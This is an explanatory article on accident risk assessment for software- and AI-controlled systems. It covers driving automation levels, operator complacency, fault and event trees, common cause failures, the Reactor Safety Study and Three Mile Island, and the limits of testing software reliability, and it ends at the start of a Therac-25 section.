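# Accident risk assessment for systems run by AI and automation, from fault analysis to operator error

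## What has to be estimated when software acts and a person watches

Accident risk assessment estimates how likely a technical system is to cause harm by accident, and how bad the harm would be. Engineers use the estimates to choose between designs, and regulators use them to decide whether a plant may run or an aircraft may fly. Engineers developed the older methods for machinery such as pumps, valves and relays. Software now runs much of that machinery, and some of that software gets its behaviour from training on data instead of written rules. The people who used to work the controls now often watch a computer work them. Many accidents in such systems require both a software error and a failure by the person watching to catch it. Estimating how often these failures coincide is harder than estimating how often either happens, largely because a person's attention depends on how well the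 software has worked so far.

### Accident, hazard, risk and operator

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of software safety, defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Hatanaka quotes this definition in *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, along with its qualification that an accident need not be unexpected. For example, if a car maker knows that its cameras occasionally miss a certain kind of obstacle, and even says so in the manual, a resulting collision is still an accident.

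This definition excludes intentional harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same division, with separate chapters on malicious use and malfunctions. Some safety engineers use a broader definition. The slides of a *UMich Aero Lecture* on Leveson's approach count intentional losses as accidents too, so that one analysis can cover both safety and security. Separating the two is useful for estimating frequency, because past experience gives some indication of how often a sensor will wear out but is a weaker guide to attacks, which are timed to avoid detection.

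Accident risk assessment also covers misuse without ill intent. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, a driver who reads messages while the car steers itself is ignoring the manual but wishes nobody harm. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a similar case, a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. US investigators found that the car's design let the driver use the automation in ways that the manufacturer's own guidance ruled out.

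A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident if conditions turn bad. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual of a hazard analysis method, uses a nuclear plant as an example. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, and they may have no say over the town's location, so the release is the hazard. The handbook also warns analysts against mistaking causes, such as "brake failure" or "operator is distracted", for hazards. For a vehicle, the hazard is that it does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. A software fault, an inattentive person, or both together can cause this. An analyst who identifies the hazard first is less likely to stop after finding one of its causes.

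Risk combines the probability of an accident with its severity. The AI Act defines it in nearly the same way, but refers to harm rather than accidents. A probability of one in a million means little without a unit, such as per hour of flight, per mile of driving or per year of plant operation.

The operator is the person who supervises the automated system or can override it. This may be a driver, a pilot, a plant operator, someone who assists a driverless car remotely, or the user of an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf). The word can have a different meaning in law; in the AI Act, an "operator" is whoever makes, supplies or deploys an AI system, which is usually a company and rarely the person at the controls.

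### Who acts and who watches

When software only gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts, as when a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a shadow or a pilot reads a suggested diversion. Harm follows only if the advice is wrong or missing and the person goes along with the error. The person usually has access to the evidence and often has time to check it.

When a machine acts and a person supervises, the machine carries on whether or not the person is watching, as when an autopilot holds altitude, a control system feeds a reactor or a car keeps to its lane. If the machine makes an error, the error goes uncorrected unless the supervisor steps in. To prevent damage, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act in time, sometimes within seconds.

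The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. Its scale has six levels, and PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, still describes it as the industry's standard language. The table below follows SAE International's (2022) chart for drivers.

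| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2 (partial driving automation) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drive, supervise constantly and step in as needed |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
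| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives, under all conditions | Nothing |

For risk assessment, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, in PAVE's wording, "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 upward the system drives within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and tasks its makers designed it for. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent edition of the standard, gives examples of Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 feature might drive in heavy motorway traffic but depend on the person to take over when it fails or leaves its domain. A Level 4 feature might drive on ordinary city-centre streets, inside a boundary set in its software, and handle such situations unaided. The standard uses "automated driving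 system" only for Levels 3 to 5, and "driving automation system" for everything from Level 1 up. These terms are easy to confuse, but their crash counts are not interchangeable.

A level of driving automation applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. The level describes the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person is doing. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. An analyst can therefore use the level to identify who should be watching, but needs other evidence to determine whether anyone is.

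In the remaining arrangement, the machine acts and a person at a distance helps on request. The industry calls this remote assistance, and its definitions exclude driving. AVSC (2023), a consortium within SAE, describes it as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. Practice is less uniform than the definitions, since Tesla said in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a survey of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, that its remote staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

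Remote assistants answer specific requests from a car's software rather than watching as a driver is supposed to. The software can use the answer or reject it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. This arrangement can fail in two ways. If the software does not detect that it is in difficulty, it sends no request and the assistant has no chance to help. If it does send a request, the assistant may answer wrongly and the car may act on the answer. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office contrasted this with a finding by federal investigators that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

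### A car comes upon a stopped vehicle

A car on a motorway is using partial driving automation to steer, keep its distance and hold its speed. The driver must watch the road throughout and has very little else to do. The car in front changes lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle ahead.

A collision now happens only if the system fails to brake in time and the driver also fails to brake or steer away in time. Here "the system" means everything in the car that can brake without the driver, including automatic emergency braking, which SAE International leaves off its scale because it acts only for a moment. If either the system or the driver responds in time, there is no accident, and quite possibly no record that anything went wrong.

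On paper the driver is a safeguard, like a relief valve on a boiler. The EU's AI Act gives people the same function. Its rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14* as amended to July 2026, will require makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output, override them and stop them. This oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. Designers sometimes rely on the person even more. According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Uber's developers left emergency braking for an imminent crash out of the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 because they assumed that its operator would intervene.

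An analyst who treats the driver like a valve can estimate how often the system fails to brake, estimate how often a driver fails to respond, and multiply the two. The multiplication is correct only if drivers are as likely to respond when the system has failed as at any other time. One reason to doubt this is that low sun, spray from a lorry, or a dark vehicle on an unlit road can cause problems for both the cameras and the driver. Engineers have long had to allow for the same kind of dependence when a flood or a fire disables two pumps at once.

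The other reason is that a driver may get worse at watching the car because it has been performing well. A boiler has no real counterpart to this, since its relief valve does not become less reliable when the boiler behaves well. A driver who has seen the car brake smoothly behind many queues of traffic has reasonably learned that the next one will probably not require her to act. Her chance of missing a stopped vehicle therefore depends partly on the car's record, and error rates from drivers who do their own braking will not provide it.

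Better software may well make the road safer, but it makes the risk harder to assess. Suppose an update halves how often the system fails to brake. If drivers watch as closely as before, collisions from these failures also fall by half. If drivers watch less closely, the reduction is smaller, and if they become more than twice as likely to miss a failure, collisions rise. Predicting the outcome therefore requires measuring how drivers respond to the update as well as how often the software fails.

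### Complacency and bias

Researchers distinguish two problems with how people oversee automation. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, and it shows up in practice as missed failures. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself.

A stopped vehicle on the road ahead can show the difference between complacency and automation bias. A driver who has been looking at a phone and never sees the vehicle is complacent. A driver who sees a dark shape ahead, but believes a dashboard display of an empty lane, shows automation bias. Making the second driver look at the road more often would not by itself have helped, because she saw the evidence and trusted the display instead.

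Complacency and automation bias are not always easy to tell apart in real cases. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre. They say automation bias produces errors of commission, where people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they fail to act. A driver who does not brake because no alarm has sounded could be an example of either effect. The review found both effects in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent bias, which is a problem for any risk assessment that assumes operators will be attentive because the manual requires it.

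The term automation bias has a looser meaning outside the laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies it to over-reliance on automated systems in general, and Article 14 of the AI Act uses it for a tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. Both uses include much of what psychologists would call complacency.

The word "warrant" in the definition of complacency implies a standard for how much checking a system should get. Without that standard, a missed failure is not evidence of complacency, because no operator can watch everything, and one who divides her attention sensibly will still occasionally miss a failure.

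### What different kinds of evidence can show

Analysis on paper lists the combinations of failures that would be enough to cause an accident, but it cannot show that the list is complete or that its probabilities are right. Hatanaka goes further, arguing in a thesis that techniques built for electromechanical equipment do not suit software-intensive systems at all.

Experiments on operators come closest to showing cause and effect, because the researcher sets how reliable the machine is and then measures how people watch it. These experiments cannot easily reproduce several years of uneventful commuting or the risk of a real crash.

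Researchers can also test an assessment method for consistency, by having several analysts apply it to the same system, or for accuracy, by comparing its estimates with what later happened. These tests cover only the cases tried, and a method that does well on a nuclear control room may still do badly on a car.

Accident investigations reconstruct a single event in detail, often including where the operator was looking, but they do not show how many times the same combination of failures caused no harm. Operating records can supply rates because they count events across real use, but they cover only what companies log and are willing to release. When Markey's office asked the seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote assistants help their cars, all of them declined to say.

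## Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 while evaluating the Minuteman missile's launch control system for the US Air Force. Boeing soon applied it to the entire next Minuteman missile and, from about 1966, to civil aircraft. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, explains the method in detail. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) updated it for NASA as the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*.

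### Building a tree

To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the accident at the top of the page and asks what could immediately cause it, then asks the same about each cause. The process stops at basic events, which are failures the analyst does not break down further. Logic gates join the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

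Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to trace causes back one step at a time, because skipping a step can hide a cause. If a component sends no signal, an analyst who jumps straight to "it received no signal" will overlook the possibility that the component itself is broken. Their handbook's "No Miracles" rule also forbids analysts from assuming that a lucky, unexpected failure will interrupt the accident. For example, an analyst building a fault tree for a car crash cannot assume that a flat tyre will stop the car in time.

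The tree below is for a car that encounters a stopped vehicle while using partial driving automation. Each number is an invented probability per encounter.

- **Car hits the stopped vehicle** (AND gate)
  - System does not brake in time: 0.01 (OR gate)
    - Sensors miss the vehicle: 0.007
    - Software detects the vehicle but dismisses it: 0.003
  - Driver does not act in time: 0.01 (OR gate)
    - Driver is not looking at the road: 0.008
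    - Driver is looking but reacts too late: 0.002

Every event in a fault tree either happens or does not, so a driver who brakes slightly late and bumps another vehicle at walking pace counts the same as one who never brakes. To distinguish the two, an analyst has to draw separate trees for minor and serious collisions, or use an event tree.

Even without probabilities, analysts can use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. This tree has four, and each pairs one failure of the system with one failure of the driver. Analysts look first for cut sets with a single event, since that one failure would cause the accident. This tree has none, which is the advantage of having a driver as a backup to the system.

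### Putting numbers on the tree

For an OR gate with two inputs, A and B, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids counting the same encounter twice when both failures happen. For the two system failures, the exact answer is 0.009979 if they are independent, and simple addition gives 0.01. Leaving out the subtraction is called the rare-event approximation, which Stamatelatos and colleagues consider accurate enough when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

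For an AND gate, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability that B happens when A has already happened. If the failures are independent, this is the same as the ordinary probability of B. The system fails in 1 of 100 encounters and the driver in 1 of 100, so the two fail together in 1 of 10,000. The same total comes from multiplying out each minimal cut set and adding the results:

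| Minimal cut set | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| Sensors miss the vehicle; driver is not looking | 0.000056 |
| Sensors miss the vehicle; driver reacts too late | 0.000014 |
| Software dismisses the vehicle; driver is not looking | 0.000024 |
| Software dismisses the vehicle; driver reacts too late | 0.000006 |
| Total | 0.0001 |

Importance measures rank the basic events by how much they affect the accident probability. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the share of that probability that comes from cut sets containing the event. "Driver is not looking" appears in two cut sets whose probabilities add up to 0.00008, so its importance is 80 per cent. For "sensors miss the vehicle" the figure is 70 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because every collision involves two failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than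 a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the accident probability. The ranking often stays the same even when the probabilities used to calculate it are rough estimates.

Another measure, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which risk would rise if a given failure were certain. If the driver never acts, the collision probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. By this calculation, the driver reduces the risk a hundredfold, and any error in the estimated probability that the driver fails to act causes a proportional error in the collision probability.

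Hardware failure probabilities are usually calculated from failure rates. A part that fails at a constant rate λ has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of failing within time t, which is close to λt when λt is small. The best evidence for λ is a record of the same part in the same service, and the weakest is a general reliability handbook. Software and people do not fail at a steady rate, so their failure probabilities have to be estimated by other methods.

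### When one cause defeats both safeguards

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on independence, and darkness is enough to upset it. Suppose that a tenth of the encounters happen at night on unlit roads, where the system and the driver each fail 5.5 per cent of the time. In the other nine tenths, each fails 0.5 per cent of the time. On average each still fails in exactly 1 of 100 encounters, so a test that measured them separately would find no change. But the chance that both fail is now:

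0.1 × 0.055² + 0.9 × 0.005² = 0.000325

That is about 1 in 3,000, more than three times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the night-time encounters. A dirty windscreen could have a similar effect if the camera is behind the same glass as the driver.

An analyst who knows about darkness can put it into the tree and calculate night and day separately. For shared causes that nobody has identified, engineers most often use the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its partner. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then:

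P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. With p at 0.01, a β of 10 per cent gives 0.00108, about eleven times the independent estimate, and even a β of 1 per cent roughly doubles that estimate.

Common cause failures have a larger effect when a system has more safeguards. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three identical components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the components are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. They warn that leaving out common cause failures can significantly underestimate the chance of system failure, and advise including them wherever a system relies on identical active parts.

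This model is a poor fit for a driver and a camera. Engineers estimate β from records of similar parts failing together, such as two valves with the same manufacturing defect, and comparable records for a camera and a driver are hard to find. The model also assumes that something has disabled both safeguards, so it has no term for a driver who has stopped watching because the camera has been right for months. Including that effect requires a correction for dependence between the machine and the person.

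Fault trees also represent two-way influence poorly. In a car that monitors its driver, the car's warnings and the driver's attention affect each other. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut such loops, because otherwise the tree would show a system as a cause of its own failure. Cutting the loops keeps the logic sound but removes the interaction from the model.

### Event trees and probabilistic risk assessment

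An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as the car in front changing lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works. If the system brakes in time, the path ends safely; otherwise, the tree splits again on whether the driver acts. Further splits can deal with severity, such as whether the car was still moving fast at impact and whether the airbags opened.

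An event tree can produce a rate because the initiating event has a frequency. If a car meets a stopped vehicle like this once every 1,000 miles (again an invented number), and 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision, there will be one such collision every 10 million miles.

The probability at each split applies only to cases that have reached that point. The probability at the driver's split is therefore the chance that a driver fails to act when the system has already failed to brake. A general figure for driver error measures something else, and a reader can't tell from the diagram whether an analyst has used it by mistake.

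A probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees and fault trees. The event trees lay out the possible courses of an accident, and a fault tree gives the probability of failure at each branch point. This lets analysts estimate how often a whole safety system will fail, even if it has never failed before, provided they have failure data on its pumps, valves and wiring.

Three other common methods ask different questions:

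- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** takes one component at a time and asks how it could fail and what would follow. The result is a table, often with a column for severity. It is good at finding single failures that matter, but an entry for a blocked camera will not reveal that the driver was looking away. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against stitching these tables together into a fault tree, because nothing ensures that they contain all the causes or show how the causes are related.
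- **A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** asks how a process could depart from what its designers intended. A team goes through the design of a chemical plant section by section, applying guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and temperature. For each deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards.
- **Layer of protection analysis** asks whether one accident scenario has enough independent safeguards. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard, usually in round powers of ten, and compares the result with a target. A safeguard counts only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards. On a strict reading, a driver who shares the camera's trouble with darkness would not earn full credit.

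### The Reactor Safety Study, its critics and Three Mile Island

NASA gave up on this kind of calculation for more than two decades. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that, early in the Apollo project, the estimated chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low. Discouraged, the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

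Fault trees and event trees had their first large test in the nuclear industry. The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished it. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people, who took three years and spent about four million dollars. They had to estimate the risk rather than measure it because US plants of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

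The team drew event trees with thousands of possible accident paths and used fault trees to find the probability that each safety system would fail. They then combined the possible radioactive releases with weather and population data, giving 140,000 combinations. They estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. The study's executive summary compared the chance that an accident among 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people to the chance that a meteorite would.

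The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds. They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common cause failures. They also noted that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a core melt probability well below what experience had established.

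Science Applications, Inc., a contractor, compared the Lewis review with earlier critiques by the electricity industry's research institute in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, whereas others thought the estimate could be too high or too low. It agreed that the study understated the uncertainty, and judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

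The reviewers' best illustration of a shared cause was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. It disabled supposedly independent safety systems, including all eleven of the reactor's relief valves, the last four after five and a half hours. The Reactor Safety Study treated the failure of those four as a random event and calculated a 63 per cent chance of it happening sooner. Lewis and colleagues objected that the valves had failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. They wrote that, by the study's reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next one. The same objection can apply to software, which may fail every time a particular set of conditions arises.

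Browns Ferry also showed how hard it is to represent human actions in a fault tree or event tree, since a human error started the fire and human improvisation saved the reactor. Lewis and colleagues thought the Reactor Safety Study had probably given operators too little credit for controlling accidents, but might also have missed sequences in which their errors had serious consequences. They saw no easy way to weigh one problem against the other.

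The NRC accepted the review in January 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, particularly for comparing designs or accident sequences.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then opened and failed to close, letting cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which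 had started automatically.

The accident confirmed much of the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of dangers. The study had identified unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and the accident involved all three. Only six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding. The accident was harder to reconcile with the study's estimate of the overall probability of a core melt, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 500 reactor-years is about 1 in 40, and the American industry had accumulated only a few hundred. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but it is consistent with the reviewers' view that the study's error bounds were too narrow.

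Three Mile Island also exposed a gap in how analysts represent operators. The emergency cooling worked until the operators turned it down. Fault trees usually include errors of omission, or failures to act. Twenty-three years after the accident, Stamatelatos and colleagues wrote that analysts generally leave out errors of commission, wrong actions that make matters worse, because there are too many possibilities to list and no good way to assign probabilities. The tree for the stopped vehicle likewise includes a driver who does nothing, but not one who presses the accelerator and overrides braking that would have prevented the crash.

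After the accident, the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment to examine the safety of its plants. The regulator, the NRC, also took more care over review. In 1989 it formed a special committee to check its assessment of five plants, which updated the Reactor Safety Study.

### A ship's bridge with nobody on it

*Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023) applies these trees to automation on cargo ships. It compares an ordinary bridge, where an officer is on watch, with a system that the German-funded B ZERO project is developing to navigate a ship on the open sea for up to eight hours with no officer on the bridge. The crew remain on board, and an alarm calls them if the system meets a situation it cannot handle.

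They identified 27 hazardous conditions and built 63 fault trees, which fed probabilities into event trees. One sequence begins with another ship on a collision course. Its next branches cover whether the automatic lookout fails, then the collision avoidance software, then the handover to the crew. The last two cover whether a person carries out the manoeuvre and whether the other ship gets out of the way. The team took most of the equipment and human error figures from earlier publications, and relied on preliminary tests and expert opinion for the new software.

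| Outcome, after a blackout or machinery failure | Unattended bridge | Attended bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Collision after a blackout | 0.000000344 | 0.000000117 |
| Collision after a machinery failure | 0.00000037 | 0.00000111 |
| Collision, both combined | 0.000000714 | 0.00000122 |
| Foundering, both combined | 0.000757 | 0.00796 |

Yildiz and colleagues describe the unattended bridge as safer by an order of magnitude, except for collisions after a blackout. This matches their figures for foundering, which is about ten times less likely with the unattended bridge, but the combined collision probability is only 1.7 times lower. After a blackout, a collision is nearly three times more likely with the unattended bridge, because the loss of power also disables the system that would have called the crew.

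The overall advantage comes from an AND gate. An accident on an attended bridge may need only a failure by the crew, but on an unattended one both the system and the crew have to fail, so the paper counts automation as an additional barrier. Whether it is additional depends on the crew being as capable when called to the bridge as they would have been on watch. The published inputs include a 4.8 per cent chance that the handover fails and a 2.3 per cent chance of human error. Neither changes with how long the crew have been away from the bridge, or with how many uneventful voyages have led them to expect no alarm.

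The paper's sensitivity analysis shows that the collision probability depends heavily on these figures. Whether a person carries out the manoeuvre was among the strongest influences, and failure of the handover mattered more than failure of any other part of the B ZERO system.

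## Estimating how often software and learned models fail

Analysts often have to assign a failure probability to new software, as the team that compared ships' bridges did. Pumps of the same model wear out in similar ways, so analysts can use the records of old pumps to estimate how often new ones will fail. A newly written program has no such record and does not wear out.

### Why hardware failure rates do not carry over

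Software faults are design or coding mistakes that are in the program from the start. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call software reliability meaningless in one sense, since a program either meets its specification or does not. Failures look random because inputs from the outside world vary and occasionally trigger a fault.

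A program's failure probability therefore depends on where people use it. Suppose braking software has a fault that appears only when a motorcycle is directly in front of a lorry. A car on a quiet island might run for years without trouble, while an identical car in a large city might fail within a week. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly between sites. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

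Software also gives engineers less room for safety margins. An engineer who is unsure about a steel beam can make it thicker and test it under more weight than it will ever carry. A program often has nothing comparable to weight that engineers can increase in a test, and it may fail on an input of 100 even if it works for 99 and 101.

### What failure-free testing can prove

Testers can still treat a program as a sealed box, feed it realistic inputs and count the failures. The best possible result is no failures at all. Suppose the program has a fixed probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is:

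(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest value of p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If it failed more often than that, it would get through 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. The same rule works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials.

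Civil aviation is the usual example of a demanding target, requiring less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system which just meets this target has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many such systems, the target is not excessive. Demonstrating it by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the software running day and night, or over 340 years for a thousand copies.

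Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the test inputs match those of real use, somebody notices every wrong output, and nobody changes the program afterwards. The same arithmetic determines how many miles of driving are needed to show that a driverless car is safe.

### Attempts to get round the limit

Fixing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, and statistical models can estimate its reliability after each repair. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to a program from an earlier experiment, in which removing six faults had cut the probability of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The model predicted that the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure rate of one per billion ten-hour missions. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

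Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious analyst has to start counting failure-free hours again after each repair.

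Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much other evidence could help. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior beliefs with the test results. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To justify a median life of a million hours after the same test, the observer must already have believed that the median life was close to a million hours.

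A developer's good record is only weak evidence that its next product will be reliable. If all of n earlier products met their reliability target, and the observer knows nothing else, the estimated chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the next product will miss its target is therefore 1 in 12. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal specification, but the proof may contain a mistake, and the specification may describe the world wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would only slightly raise the level of reliability that can be demonstrated.

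These arguments apply to extreme targets, and testing can support more modest ones. Under guidelines for British nuclear power stations, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Testers may be able to run this many on a shutdown system that seldom has to act, because they do not have to wait for real emergencies. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

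### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts. But a second copy of the same program doesn't protect against a design fault, because both copies contain it. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby. On its first flight, in June 1996, both shut down because of the same software error, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Hatanaka recounts that the error was in a function that engineers had kept from Ariane 4, though it served no purpose after lift-off.

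A more promising idea is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote. Butler and Finelli show how much this could reduce failures if the programs failed independently. Suppose there are three programs, each wrong on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the programs' failures are not independent, it could be as high as 1 in 100.

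In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, written separately from one specification, on the same million inputs. The programs were good, failing on average on 7 inputs in 10,000. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Butler and Finelli report far more coincident failures than that, enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Later experiments by other researchers gave the same result.

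One explanation for why separately written programs fail on the same inputs is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers' mistakes are not similar, because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too. Darkness, for example, makes both a camera and a driver more likely to fail.

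Writing several versions of a program improves reliability, but nobody can say by how much when the system has to be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but that actually do so once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

### Standards ask for rigour instead of a rate

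Because of these limits, standards bodies mostly regulate how developers work. In civil aviation, the DO-178 guidance sorts software into levels by the worst effect its failure could have. Higher levels require more reviews, testing and independent checks. The guidance sets no failure rate for the finished program. Littlewood and Strigini quote its explanation that the available methods of estimating one were not trustworthy enough.

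IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also uses levels of rigour but allows more use of measurement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its top level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Rigorous development very likely produces better software, but no accepted formula converts a level of rigour into a failure probability. An analyst drawing a fault tree therefore still lacks a probability to enter for software failure. Littlewood and Strigini recommend at least recalculating the overall risk with pessimistic values for that probability.

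### Therac-25

The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, assigned probabilities to computer errors in their fault tree without stating a basis for them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

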